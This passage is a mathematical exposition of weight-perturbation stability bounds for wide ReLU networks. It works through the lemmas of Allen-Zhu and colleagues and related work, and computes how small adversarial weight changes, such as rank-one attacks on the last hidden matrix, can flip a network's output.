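An adversary who picks x after seeing the weights can do somewhat better, by aiming at neurons that happen to respond strongly. Claim 8.5 limits this. With probability at least 1 − e^{−Ω(s log m)}, every such x leads to a y that splits into y₁ + y₂, where

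```
length of y₁          ≤ O(√(s/m) · log m)
largest entry of y₂   ≤ 2·√(log m)/√m
```

The proof starts with a fixed x and a freshly drawn final matrix, which makes the entries of y independent Gaussians. Entries above √(log m)/√m are then rare, and the proof counts how many exceed this level by factors of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These large entries form y₁, and the others form y₂. To cover every x, the proof checks a list of about e^{O(s log m)} vectors, so it must allow for roughly s unusually large entries, which is why s appears in the bound on y₁.

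The spread-out part y₂ still contains most of the length, but it switches very few neurons in the next layer. If no entry changes by more than b, only neurons within b of zero can switch, and there are about b·m^(3/2) of them. Each contributes at most b to the vector of switched neurons, so the length of that vector is at most of order (b√m)^(3/2). The spread-out change itself can have length b√m. A spread-out change of length 0.001 therefore adds only about 0.00003 through switching, while a concentrated change of the same length could add the full 0.001.

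This is why statement (a) uses different measures of size for its two parts. With a single bound on length, we would have to assume that an adversary could concentrate the spread-out change on the neurons nearest to zero.

### How the constant stays fixed

Now put s = mω^(2/3)L into Claim 8.5. The factor √(s/m) becomes ω^(1/3)L^(1/2), so each layer's switched neurons add a concentrated change of at most order ωL^(3/2) · ω^(1/3)L^(1/2) log m. Summing over the layers and including the fresh damage gives

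```
length of p_ℓ ≤ 2c₁L^(3/2)ω + O(ω²L⁴√(log m) + ω^(4/3)L³ log m)
```

Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume a bound of 4c₁L^(3/2)ω for the layers below. The first term on the right contributes half of this and doesn't depend on the assumed bound, because c₁ comes from Lemma 7.3a. The constants from earlier layers enter only through the other terms, which contain additional powers of ω. If ω is small enough, those terms add up to at most the other half. Layer ℓ then also satisfies the bound 4c₁L^(3/2)ω, so the constant is the same for every layer.

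The induction requires the switching term, ω^(4/3)L³ log m, to be smaller than L^(3/2)ω. This holds only if ω^(1/3) is below 1/(L^(3/2) log m), which means ω must be below 1/(L^(9/2) log³ m). At ω = 10⁻⁶, with ten layers of width 4096 and all constants set to 1, the switching term is about 2.6 times as large as L^(3/2)ω, so the induction doesn't close. The proof then can't rule out runaway feedback between movement and switching, although the network may still be stable.

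The radius is thus small largely because the ReLU has a sharp corner. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute most of their polynomial factors to a worst-case treatment of this corner, and they expect significantly better bounds for smooth activation functions, where neurons have no on–off boundary to cross. Within the ReLU proof, the switching term is the obvious place to look for a larger radius, since the interaction term ω²L⁴√(log m) would allow a much larger ω of order 1/(L^(5/2)√(log m)).

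### One random draw, every perturbation

An adversary has infinitely many perturbations to choose from, and the proof never lists them. It asks four things of the random weights:

- The activations must have lengths close to 1.
- The long products must not amplify too much.
- Only a limited number of total inputs may lie near zero.
- Every disturbance at few neurons must spread out in the way that Claim 8.5 describes.

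None of these conditions depends on W′. Once a draw of the weights meets all four, the remaining steps are deterministic inequalities that hold for any W′ within the budget. The proof therefore holds even if the adversary inspects every weight before choosing W′.

Unlike the perturbation, the input must be fixed before the weights are drawn for the lemma to apply, because each of the four conditions refers to the activations or sign patterns that a particular input produces. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove the lemma for one input, then add up the failure probabilities over a fixed list of n inputs, all of length 1 with a last coordinate of 1/√2 that acts as a bias.

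To cover every possible input, the list would need an entry close to every image of 784 pixels. The number of entries would then be exponential in 784, and the failure probability for each entry would have to be correspondingly small. By a rough count, with L = 10 and every hidden constant equal to 1, this would require hundreds of millions of neurons per layer.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that gradient descent needs the bounds only at the weights it visits, whereas the proof establishes them throughout a region. They suggest that this could explain why practical networks need much less width than the theory requires. A defender still needs the bounds throughout the region, because an attacker can choose any weights in it.

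### Perturbed products and the backward matrix

Lemma 8.2 tracks one vector per input, but training also depends on the matrices that carry a disturbance from one layer to another. Lemma 8.6 shows that they survive the attack too. Take any product of consecutive layers, add to each sign matrix a diagonal matrix D″ with at most s non-zero entries between −3 and 3, and add to each weight matrix a W′ within the budget. The spectral norm of the product remains O(√L), provided that

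```
s ≤ O(m/(L³ log m))    and    ω ≤ O(1/L^(3/2))
```

The failure probability is at most e^{−Ω(s log m)}, and the bound holds for every choice of the D″ and the W′.

The proof first keeps the original weights and expands the product of the sums D + D″. Each resulting term is a chain of original layers, broken up by any D″ factors it contains. The stretch between two consecutive D″ factors starts and ends at few neurons, so Lemma 7.3d bounds its norm by 1/(100·L^(3/2)). Terms with many D″ factors therefore contribute little. The second step expands the sums W + W′ in the same way. Each W′ contributes a factor of order L^(−3/2), which offsets the extra √L from splitting the product and the L possible positions of W′.

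The printed proof of the first step has a gap. A term with a single D″ contains no stretch between two interruptions, so the proof bounds it only by a constant. There can be almost L such terms, so the proof gives O(L) for their sum, not the stated O(√L). The stated bound is probably still right, and repeating the covering argument of Lemma 7.3a with the D″ included should recover it. The extra choices multiply the number of cases by only e^{O(sL log m)}, and sL log m is at most of order m/L². The gap does not affect Lemma 8.2, which doesn't rely on Lemma 8.6.

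Applying Lemma 8.6 to an actual attack means setting s to the number of neurons the attack can switch, mω^(2/3)L. The condition on s then requires ω to be at most of order 1/(L⁶ log^(3/2) m). For ten layers of width 4096, this limit is 4 × 10⁻⁸, slightly stricter than the limit in Lemma 8.2, and the difference grows with depth.

Lemma 8.7 applies the same method to the backward matrix, the product of the readout and all the layers above a given one. By Lemma 7.4b, its spectral norm at initialisation is at most of order √(m/d). With s as above, the attack changes it by at most

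```
O(ω^(1/3) · L² · √(m log m) / √d)
```

The cube root makes this guarantee much weaker than the one for activations. Relative to √(m/d), the change is of order ω^(1/3)L²√(log m). At the largest ω that Lemma 8.2 permits for ten layers of width 4096, this expression is 1.1, so the bound allows a change about as large as the bound on the matrix. Reducing the expression to 0.1 requires an ω of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Gradients depend on the backward matrix, so their guaranteed region of stability is much smaller than that of the activations.

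Lemma 8.6 also points to a better bound on how far the activations move. When a neuron's total input changes, the ReLU multiplies the difference by a factor between 0 and 1. If the neuron doesn't switch, this factor is its entry in the original sign matrix, which is 0 or 1. The movement of the activations is therefore a sum of L terms, each of which multiplies the change introduced at one layer by a product of the kind that Lemma 8.6 covers, with D″ non-zero only at switched neurons. Each product has norm O(√L), so the total is O(ωL^(3/2)). Allen-Zhu and colleagues state this rate for any two sets of weights close enough to initialisation. For ten layers, L^(3/2) is 32, compared with 912 for the expression in (c) at width 4096. The better bound can't replace Lemma 8.2, because its proof requires first showing that few neurons switch.

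### The recurrent original and a parallel proof

The argument first appeared in the paper on recurrent networks, less than two weeks before the feedforward version. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same matrix W at each of L steps. Reusing W makes the problem harder because the second use is not independent of the first. Allen-Zhu and colleagues split each new activation vector into a part in the span of earlier activations and a part in a new direction. On the new direction, W still behaves like a fresh random matrix. On the old span, which has at most nL dimensions, W acts as a tall, thin matrix if m is much larger than nL. It can then stretch a vector by only about √2, compared with 2.83 for the full square matrix, so extra width does reduce an amplification factor here.

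The recurrent lemma writes its budget as τ₀/√m, where τ₀ may be any quantity within certain polynomial limits. With ω in place of τ₀/√m, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Recurrent | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted ω | τ₀/√m | 1/(C·L^(9/2)·log³ m) |
| Neurons that switch | O(mω^(2/3)L^(10/3)) | O(mω^(2/3)L) |
| Movement of activations | O(ωL⁶) | O(ωL^(5/2)√(log m)) |
| Amplification by a long product | O(L³) | O(√L) |
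| Failure probability | e^{−Ω(mω^(4/3)L⁶)} | e^{−Ω(mω^(2/3)L)} |

The exponent 2/3 on ω is the same in both counts of switched neurons because it comes from the Gaussian density near zero, not from the architecture. The powers of L differ greatly. For ten steps, L⁶ is a million. Some of this factor is slack, because the recurrent proof cuts a general vector into L³ blocks and adds up their lengths as if each could be as long as the whole vector. Adding them up as in the proof of Lemma 7.3a would reduce L³ to L^(3/2). Allen-Zhu and colleagues didn't try to tighten the power of L, and they conjecture that a constant bound may be possible. The infinite-width calculation of Pennington and colleagues, in which the greatest stretch grows like √L, seems to rule that out for independent layers.

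The recurrent paper gives the clearest account of how the induction closes. Leaving out polynomials in L and n, the concentrated part of the movement starts with length m^(−1/2), and one pass through switching and spreading reduces it to m^(−2/3). The ratio, m^(1/6), has to absorb every constant and every power of L and n. It is only 4 at width 4096, and reaching 1,000 would take a width of 10¹⁸. The feedforward proof replaces m^(1/6) with ω^(−1/3), so its slack comes from a small budget and the required width doesn't grow as steeply.

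A follow-up, *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?* (2019), reuses the recurrent lemma. As before, the input sequence is fixed in advance, and the lemma holds for every W′ of size up to a multiple of 1/√m.

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018) built a convergence proof on a similar idea in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, at about the same time as the feedforward paper. They show that gradient descent stays inside a small region around the Gaussian starting weights, where the training loss is well behaved. Their network sorts inputs into two classes, and its fixed readout has equal numbers of +1 and −1 entries. They train every matrix below the readout, so their region has to allow for changes to the input matrix, which Lemma 8.2 leaves unchanged. Hidden layers may also differ in width by up to a factor of two.

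Zou and colleagues emphasise that their assumption about the data is milder, because only inputs with different labels must lie some distance apart. This matters for training but not for forward stability, since Lemma 8.2 doesn't use the distance between inputs. Both approaches otherwise require Gaussian starting weights, a finite training set, and a width polynomial in the number of examples and the depth. The second proof makes the general strategy more credible, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to networks of ordinary width.

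### What extra width buys

Lemma 8.2 becomes slightly weaker as the width m grows, because the permitted ω shrinks like 1/log³ m and the bound on the movement in (c) grows like √(log m). The following figures are for ten layers, with every unspecified constant set to 1.

| Width m | Largest permitted ω | Movement bound as a multiple of ω | mω^(2/3)L at the largest ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 912 | 0.6 |
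| 65,536 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,053 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,175 | 52 |

The last column, which is the exponent in the failure probability, improves quickly with width. At width 4096 the lemma allows a failure probability of e^(−0.6), or about 55 per cent, for a single input. At width 65,536 this falls to half a per cent, which still isn't enough for a list of 50,000 inputs, because the probabilities add up. Keeping the chance of failure over the whole list to one per cent takes a width of about 240,000. The constants could shift these figures considerably in either direction, but extra width would still make the bound more likely to hold without making it smaller, as with Lemma 7.3.

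The same column also gives, up to a constant, the number of neurons that may switch in each layer. At width 4096 this number is only 0.6, which explains the poor probability. No draw can reliably keep the number of neurons near zero below a small multiple of 0.6, because a single such neuron already exceeds that limit.

A simple attack shows that the response itself can't vanish as networks get wider. For one input, let the adversary add to each hidden matrix

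```
W′_ℓ = ω · h_ℓ h_{ℓ−1}ᵀ / (‖h_ℓ‖ · ‖h_{ℓ−1}‖)
```

This perturbation has spectral norm ω. It raises the total input of every active neuron in proportion to that neuron's activation and does not change the input of the others. No neuron switches on or off, and every layer lengthens its activation vector by a factor of about 1 + ω. After L layers, the activations have moved by about Lω, regardless of width. If the sharper rate holds, the worst possible movement for ten layers is therefore between 10ω and a constant times 32ω.

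Both ends of that range describe a well-behaved network. The guarantee is weak because it requires ω to be very small. Storing the weights of a 4096-wide Gaussian matrix as 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds each one by a relative error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. These errors have random signs, and together they form a perturbation with a spectral norm of about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding alone therefore exceeds the 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ that the lemma permits with C = 1.

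## Does stability of the hidden layers protect the output?

Stability of the hidden layers does not protect the output. Lemma 8.2 covers the network only up to the last hidden activations h_L, and the readout B can amplify a change in them by about √(m/d), where m is the width and d the number of outputs. For one output and a width of 10,000, that is a factor of 100, so moving h_L by one per cent of its length can move the output by 1, which is as large as a typical output. It remains to check whether a small weight change can move h_L in the direction that B amplifies most. The figures below are calculated for the random initialisation, not measured on real networks.

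### A rank-one attack on the last hidden matrix

Suppose the network has a single output whose sign gives the decision. The readout is then a vector b of m independent Gaussian entries with variance 1, and its Euclidean norm is about √m. The adversary knows the weights and the input, and changes only W_L.

1. The output responds only to neurons that are on. Keep the entries of b for those neurons and set the rest to zero. The result, D_L b, has length about √(m/2), because about half the neurons are on.
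2. The most effective direction for a push is therefore u = D_L b / ‖D_L b‖.
3. The adversary adds the same kind of rank-one matrix as before, W′_L = ω·u·h_{L−1}ᵀ / ‖h_{L−1}‖, which moves the layer's total inputs by about ωu.
4. If no neuron switches, the output moves by ω‖D_L b‖, or about ω√(m/2).

Before the attack, b and h_L are independent, so the output is Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1. A shift of 3 against the sign of the output reverses the decision in 99.7 per cent of random draws. The budget for such a shift is ω = 3/√(m/2):

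| Width m | ω for a shift of 3 | Share of the matrix's spectral norm | Root-mean-square change per weight, relative to a typical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.066 | 2.3% | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0042 | 0.15% | 0.0003% |

At width 10,000, the output moves by three times its typical size even though the hidden layers barely change. The last hidden activations move by about four per cent of their length, and the earlier layers do not move at all.

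Step 4 ignores the fact that neurons stop contributing when the attack pushes them below zero. Under the Gaussian density, this reduces the shift by a fraction ω/π, or 1.3 per cent at width 10,000. The adversary can also avoid this reduction by raising only the active neurons that have positive readout weights. No neuron then switches, however large ω is, and the output rises by about ω√m/2.

The attack works because b and h_L are almost perpendicular beforehand. At width 10,000, b has length 100 and h_L has length 1, but their inner product is only about 1 because the cosine of the angle between them is about 1/100. Moving h_L slightly along b is therefore enough to outweigh the original output. A random Gaussian change with the same spectral norm, 0.042, rarely moves h_L far in this direction. It typically changes the output by 0.015, about 200 times less than the attack does.

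### Rescaling the readout

The attack would flip the output's sign even if the readout's variance shrank as the network got wider, instead of staying at 1/d, because multiplying B by any constant multiplies the output and the shift equally. If the entries of b have variance 1/m, for example, the readout has length 1 at every width. At m = 10,000 the typical output is then 0.01 and the attack moves it by 0.03, so the sign still flips. A smaller readout helps only if the absolute size of the output matters, and it also makes all the network's outputs close to zero.

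Zou and colleagues use a ±1 readout, whose length is exactly √m, so the same attack again shifts the output by about ω√(m/2). The typical output is slightly smaller, about 0.83, because the readout's positive and negative entries cancel the average activation.

The number of outputs doesn't matter either. With d outputs, an adversary who wants class j to overtake class i targets the difference between their rows of B. The attack changes y_j − y_i by about ω√(m/d), and the typical size of y_j − y_i is √(2/d), so the ratio is again ω√(m/2). Many decisions can be changed by a shift of less than three typical sizes. With ten outputs, the largest exceeds the second largest by only 0.17 on average at initialisation, and at width 10,000 an ω of 0.0054 closes that gap.

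Lemma 8.2 forbids changes to B, but this restriction isn't what leaves the output exposed. A change to B with spectral norm ω moves the output by at most about ω, far less than the same ω in W_L. (The comparison is closer if the budget is a percentage of each matrix's own norm. At width 10,000 with one output, 1.5 per cent of the readout's norm is 1.5, so that change can move the output by 1.5.)

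### All layers at once

The gradient of the output with respect to a weight matrix gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. For a single input, Zou and colleagues write the gradient for each hidden matrix W_ℓ as the outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one. One vector is the layer's incoming activations h_{ℓ−1}, and the other is the readout vector propagated back through the layers above.

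At initialisation this backward vector has a length of about √(m/2) in every layer, for the same reason that the activations keep their length. Each hidden matrix is therefore about as good a target as the last one. If the adversary spends ω in all L of them, the output moves by

```
L · ω · √(m/2)
```

to first order, which means ignoring switching and the interactions between layers. For ten layers of width 10,000, a shift of 3 then needs an ω of only 0.0042 per layer.

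Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a matching upper bound in Claim 11.2. The output moves by at most O(L√(m/d)) times the spectral norm of the change, provided the weights stay close enough to initialisation. Multiplying their bound on the hidden activations, of order L^(3/2), by the norm of the readout would give L^(3/2)√(m/d). Their bound is smaller by a factor of √L because they bound the readout together with the layers beneath it, as in Lemma 7.4b. The attack shows that no bound proportional to ω can have a smaller power of L or m.

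### The best first-order change for several inputs

An adversary may want to move the outputs for several inputs at the same time, some up and some down. Choose a number c_i for each input, positive for up and negative for down, and try to increase the sum of the c_i·y_i. Its gradient with respect to one hidden matrix is a matrix G, the sum of one rank-one term per input. The singular value decomposition splits G into perpendicular directions:

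```
G = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ
```

The u's are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and so are the v's. The σ's are positive numbers, the singular values, and k is at most the number of inputs. To first order, a change W′ increases the sum by

```
σ_1 · u_1ᵀW′v_1 + … + σ_k · u_kᵀW′v_k
```

A spectral norm of at most ω limits each factor uᵀW′v to ω, so the total is at most ω(σ_1 + … + σ_k). The adversary reaches this maximum with

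```
W′ = ω · (u_1 v_1ᵀ + … + u_k v_kᵀ)
```

The optimal change keeps the gradient's singular vectors and sets every non-zero singular value to ω. For a single input, this is the rank-one attack again. Under a Frobenius budget, the optimal change is instead a multiple of the gradient G, which puts most of the change into the directions where the gradient is strong. Each layer has its own budget, so the adversary can solve this problem separately for every hidden matrix and add up the gains.

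Random ReLU layers make the activations of different inputs more alike, as an example with two inputs shows. Suppose the two are perpendicular except for the last coordinate, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues set to 1/√2 for every input. The cosine between them is then 0.5. By the infinite-width formula, the cosine between their activations entering the tenth hidden matrix is about 0.9, and 86 per cent of the neurons in layer ten that are on for one input are also on for the other.

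The rank-one attack aimed at the first input therefore also moves the second output, by about 0.9 × 0.86 = 77 per cent as much. The best change for raising both outputs moves each by almost the full ω√(m/2). Raising one and lowering the other is harder, because the adversary must exploit the small differences between the activations. The two singular values are then 0.43 and 0.52 times √(m/2), so each output moves by about 0.48·ω√(m/2). At width 10,000, moving one output up by 3 and the other down by 3 takes an ω of about 0.089. This is roughly twice the budget for one input, but only three per cent of the matrix's spectral norm.

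### Nearly linear, and still steep

All of these first-order calculations treat the output as a linear function of the weight change. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 5b that this is nearly right close to initialisation. For one output and one fixed input, with high probability over the random weights W, every change W′ with spectral norm at most ω in each layer satisfies

```
y(W + W′) = y(W) + (first-order change) ± Õ(L³ · ω^(4/3) · √m)
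```

Õ is like O but also omits logarithmic factors. The theorem requires ω to be smaller than one over a polynomial in L and log m.

The error term comes mostly from neurons that switch on or off. By Lemma 8.7, they change the backward matrix by up to order ω^(1/3)L²√m. Multiplying that by ω, the new error each layer introduces, and summing over the L layers gives L³ω^(4/3)√m.

The exponent 4/3 seems to be the right one for an adversary. An attack on W_L can target only neurons whose pre-activations are slightly below zero and whose readout weights are positive. These neurons are off, so the first-order change in the output is exactly zero. But pushing them above zero raises the output, by about 0.36·ω^(4/3)√m for the best choice of pushes. At width 10,000 with ω = 0.042, this is about 0.5, compared with 3 for the direct attack.

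A network can be nearly linear in its weights and still have an unstable output. Near-linearity means that the slope hardly changes as the weights move, but it doesn't limit the slope itself, which here grows like √m. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that the theorem's error is small as long as ω is below 1/(m^(3/8)·poly(L)). At fixed depth, the first-order change can be of order m^(1/8) when ω reaches that limit, so the output of a wide enough network can change by an arbitrarily large amount while the network stays almost exactly linear.

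Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They study smooth activation functions such as tanh instead of ReLUs, and measure curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The weights are initialised as standard Gaussians, and separate factors of 1/√m keep the signal at a constant size. With this scaling, the gradient has length of order 1, while the Hessian's spectral norm is only Õ(1/√m) throughout a ball of any fixed radius R around the starting weights. A weight change of length R can therefore move the output by order R, and curvature contributes only about R²/√m.

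The Hessian and the gradient behave differently because they depend on different norms of the same vector, which contains the output's sensitivity to each neuron. In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, every sensitivity is 1/√m in size. The largest entry controls the Hessian and goes to zero as the network gets wider, but the vector's Euclidean length controls the gradient and stays at 1. Each neuron therefore has little effect on the output of a wide network, but an adversary who coordinates changes across all of them can still have an effect that doesn't shrink with width.

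Dividing every weight change by the typical weight √(2/m) turns the rank-one attack's ω into ω√(m/2), which is exactly the shift in the output. In these units, an attack that shifts the output by 3 has length 3 at every width. It looks smaller in a wider network only because the theorem's units shrink each weight. Liu and colleagues make the same conversion for weights of variance 1/m, where the gradient has length of order √m and training moves the weights by order 1/√m. They object to the common explanation that the network is linear because its weights barely move, since the movement is not small when measured against its effect on the output.

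They also point out that changing the output by r takes a weight change of length at least r divided by the largest gradient length along the way. They use this to show that training must move the weights from where they started. For a defender, the same inequality gives a lower bound on the tolerated radius. The bound is almost exact where the network is nearly linear, so if the adversary may change only one hidden matrix, the tolerated radius is about |y|/√(m/2) in the theorem's units. Near-linearity makes this radius easy to calculate but does not increase it.

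Neither result is stronger in every respect. For a fixed shift in the output, the error in Theorem 5b falls as m^(−1/6), while the curvature of smooth networks falls as m^(−1/2). At a width of a million, these factors are 0.1 and 0.001. But Liu and colleagues' constant contains the stretching factor of a layer raised to the power 2L, whereas Theorem 5b has only L³. If each layer can stretch distances by a factor of 2, the former is about a million for ten layers. Liu and colleagues also limit the Euclidean norm of the whole weight change, which is stricter than a spectral limit for changes of high rank.

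Near-linearity also depends on the architecture. Liu and colleagues show that it disappears if the network applies a non-linear function to its output, or if one hidden layer is narrow, however wide the others are. They trained ReLU networks on 60 synthetic points in three classes and measured how much the tangent kernel changed. The tangent kernel is the table of inner products between the network's gradients for different inputs, and it stays constant exactly when the network is linear in its weights. With a linear output, the change shrank as the width grew from 30 to a million, but with a softmax or swish function on the output, it stayed large. In a second experiment, the outer layers had width 10,000, and the change was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the narrow layer's width.

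None of this helps a defender much. In both exceptional cases the squared gradient length stays of order 1, so the output remains about as steep. A softmax doesn't change the decision, because it preserves the order of the outputs.

### When the theorem's own budget can move the output

So far we have not limited the adversary's ω, and 0.042 is far outside the range of Lemma 8.2. At ordinary widths, the lemma does protect the output if the adversary stays within the permitted budget. The table shows the attack on W_L with the largest ω that the lemma permits for ten layers, with the unspecified constant C set to 1.

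| Width m | Largest permitted ω | Output shift at that ω | ω for a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.000003 | 0.042 |
| 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.000008 | 0.0042 |
| 10¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.000004 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.8 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The output becomes vulnerable within the permitted budget once ω reaches about 1/√m. Setting the two equal gives

```
√m = L^(9/2) · log³ m
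```

and for ten layers the solution is m ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸, close to 10¹⁹. If the adversary attacks all ten hidden matrices together, a shift of 1 becomes possible to first order at a width of about 7 × 10¹⁶. A larger C pushes these widths up roughly in proportion to C².

At any width anyone could build, the changes the lemma permits leave the output safe only because they are smaller than ordinary rounding error. The permitted ω shrinks like 1/log³ m, while the ω needed for the attack shrinks faster, like 1/√m. In the limit of very large width, where the theorem is strongest, a permitted change can therefore still reverse the decision even though the hidden layers stay stable.

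## Does the guarantee survive training?

The guarantee survives training only if the network is so wide that training barely moves its weights, and even then it doesn't protect what the network has learned. Lemma 8.2 describes changes to a random network, so whether it still applies after training depends on how far training moves each hidden matrix in spectral norm.

### Training as a perturbation

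Take a network with one output y, readout vector b and a single training example with target y*, and let the loss be ½(y − y*)². One step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds to the last hidden matrix

```
W′_L = −η · (y − y*) · D_L b h_{L−1}ᵀ
```

This first step is the rank-one attack on the last hidden matrix, except that it pushes the output towards the correct answer instead of a wrong one. It depends on the random initial weights through b, D_L and h_{L−1}, and every later step depends on the steps before it. A bound for changes drawn independently of the weights wouldn't cover even the first step, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved stability for every change within the budget.

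The formula also gives the distance the matrix moves. At initialisation D_L b has length √(m/2), where m is the width, so the step moves the output by ηm/2 times the error. A learning rate of 2/m removes the whole error in one step and moves the matrix by √(2/m) times the error. For an error of 1 at width 10,000, the matrix moves by 0.014 in spectral norm, and a typical weight changes by one ten-thousandth of its size. If the correction is split equally among ten hidden matrices, each moves by 0.0014.

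### Fitting many examples

The convergence proof shows that the training steps don't add up to a large distance, although with n examples they could in principle. Let F be the sum of the n losses, d the number of outputs and δ the smallest distance between two inputs.

1. The initial loss is at most of order n·log² m.
2. Near the random start, the squared length of the gradient is at least of order F·δm/(dn²). Each step therefore removes at least a fraction of order ηδm/(dn²) of the remaining loss.
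3. The gradient for any one hidden matrix has length at most of order √(mnF/d), so the steps get shorter as the loss falls.
4. Because the loss falls geometrically, the lengths of the steps have a finite sum, however long training continues:

```
distance moved by each matrix ≤ O( n³ · √d · log m / (δ · √m) )
```

The learning rate cancels because smaller steps require proportionally more of them. The bound is in Frobenius norm, so it also holds in spectral norm. When training uses random batches of k examples, n^3.5/√k replaces n³. In both cases, the distance shrinks roughly like 1/√m when the data stay fixed. This is the near-initialisation regime, also called lazy training, in which the weights of a very wide network stay close to their random initial values.

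The budget in Lemma 8.2 shrinks only like 1/log³ m, so a wide enough network finishes training inside the lemma's region. The width required is enormous. Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that m is at least of order

```
n²⁴ · L¹² · d · log⁵ m / δ⁸
```

where L is the depth. Ten examples with δ = 0.1 and two hidden matrices already require more than 10³⁵ neurons per layer if the hidden constant is 1.

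The power of 24 comes from neurons that switch on or off. If training has moved the weights by ω, switching can add a fraction of order ηnL²mω^(1/3)√(log m)/d to the loss at each step. The step's reduction in the loss outweighs this increase only if ω^(1/3) is below about δ/(n³L²√(log m)). Cubing this condition, substituting the distance above for ω and solving for m gives n²⁴. Allen-Zhu and colleagues didn't try to reduce the powers.

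At ordinary widths, no proof technique could show that training stays within the region the lemma currently covers. At width 10,000, moving a single output by 1 requires changing each of ten hidden matrices by about 0.0014, which is 35,000 times the change the lemma permits with C = 1.

### A further change to the trained weights

Suppose the network is wide enough, training has moved each hidden matrix by 10⁻⁸, and an attacker then adds a change of 10⁻¹⁰. Lemma 8.2 compares both the trained network and the tampered network with the random start, but not with each other. Combining the two comparisons bounds the gap between the trained and tampered networks by a multiple of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and this bound hardly falls if the attacker's change is smaller.

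The bound in Claim 11.2 shrinks as the attacker's change gets smaller. The trained and tampered networks each differ from the random start in the on–off states of only a few neurons, so they also differ from each other in only a few. Lemma 8.6 therefore still limits how much a disturbance can grow between layers, and the hidden activations move by at most O(L^1.5) times the size of the attacker's change, the same rate as at the random start.

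Theorem 4 turns this into a statement about the loss, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues call semi-smoothness. For a smooth function, the error of a straight-line prediction shrinks with the square of the step. The corner in the ReLU adds an error that shrinks only in proportion to the step:

```
F(W + W′) ≤ F(W) + (first-order change)
          + O(ω^(1/3) · L² · √(m log m) / √d) · √(n·F(W)) · ‖W′‖
          + O(n · L² · m / d) · ‖W′‖²
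```

Here W is any set of weights within ω of the random initialisation, and W′ is a further change to those weights. ‖W′‖ is the largest spectral norm of the change to any layer, and it is also at most ω. The theorem requires ω to be within a limit of the same form as the one in Lemma 8.2.

If training has reduced the loss to zero, the first-order change and the corner term both vanish, so tampering can raise the training loss by at most O(nL²m/d)·‖W′‖². The factor of m is the square of the readout's √m, so training leaves the output about as steep as before.

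### Undoing the training

An attacker who may move the weights as far as training did can choose

```
W′ = W_start − W_trained
```

and restore the random network. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the trained network classifies 95 per cent of inputs correctly, and the random network does no better than chance. Then this change spoils at least 85 per cent of all inputs. For each of them, the tolerated radius must be smaller than the distance that training moved the weights.

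The argument works in any norm and needs no assumption about width or architecture. It also works with any earlier checkpoint that gets an input wrong in place of the random start. A worst-case guarantee covers every change within its budget, including changes that no real attacker would find, so the argument holds even though the attacker may not know the random start. Drawing a new one wouldn't help the attacker, because two independent Gaussian matrices typically differ by about 4 in spectral norm.

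In the near-initialisation regime, this limit on the tolerated radius shrinks roughly like 1/√m, so a spectral-norm guarantee for the learned decisions must also shrink as the network gets wider. The hidden activations remain stable throughout the reversal, moving by at most order L^1.5/√m for fixed data, even though the network loses everything it has learned.

An attacker can often flip a decision without returning the weights all the way to their initial values. Near those values the output is almost linear in the weights, so if training moved an output from −1 to +1, undoing about half of the weight change flips the decision. Flipping a single decision can take an even smaller change, because training had to fit all the examples at once.

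### When the hidden activations have to change

Practitioners usually want feature learning, in which hidden activations change substantially during training however wide the network is. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein showed that, for this to happen, each layer's weights and the changes to them should both have a spectral norm of order √(outputs/inputs), where outputs and inputs are the layer's output and input dimensions. For a square hidden matrix, both norms should be of order 1.

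The condition gives the readout a norm of √(d/m) when the activations of m neurons are scaled to length √m, as Yang and colleagues do. Here the activations have length 1, so the readout's norm becomes √d, which doesn't depend on the width. Under the initialisation of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, however, a readout with one output has a norm of √m.

If the readout is small and stays fixed, the last hidden activations must move far to change the output much. At width 10,000, a random readout of norm 1 produces an output of about 0.01. Raising the output to 1 without changing the readout requires moving these activations by at least 0.99, which is about equal to their norm.

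The attacker faces the same obstacle. Suppose that after training every hidden matrix has a spectral norm of at most s, the readout has a norm of at most R, and the first activations h_0 have a length of at most a. By the product bound for arbitrary weights, a change of ω in each of the L hidden matrices moves the output by at most R·a·((s + ω)^L − s^L). A decision with margin γ survives if this is below γ/√2, so the tolerated radius is at least

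```
(s^L + γ/(√2 · R · a))^(1/L) − s
```

The formula does not include the width. With R, a and γ all equal to 1 and s = 3, it gives 0.026 for three hidden matrices and 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ for ten.

The tolerated radius also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on width. For a given input, the attacker can cancel the last hidden layer's total inputs by adding −W_L h_{L−1}h_{L−1}ᵀ/‖h_{L−1}‖² to W_L. This change has a spectral norm of at most s and reduces every output to zero. At fixed depth, margin and norms, the tolerated radius therefore stays between the same two limits at every width, although for ten layers they are almost a million times apart.

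Shrinking the readout didn't help the random network, because the output shrank with it. But training has now restored the margin. For a readout of norm 1 to give an output of 1, the last activations must point largely along the readout, unless they have grown much longer. In the random network, the two are almost perpendicular.

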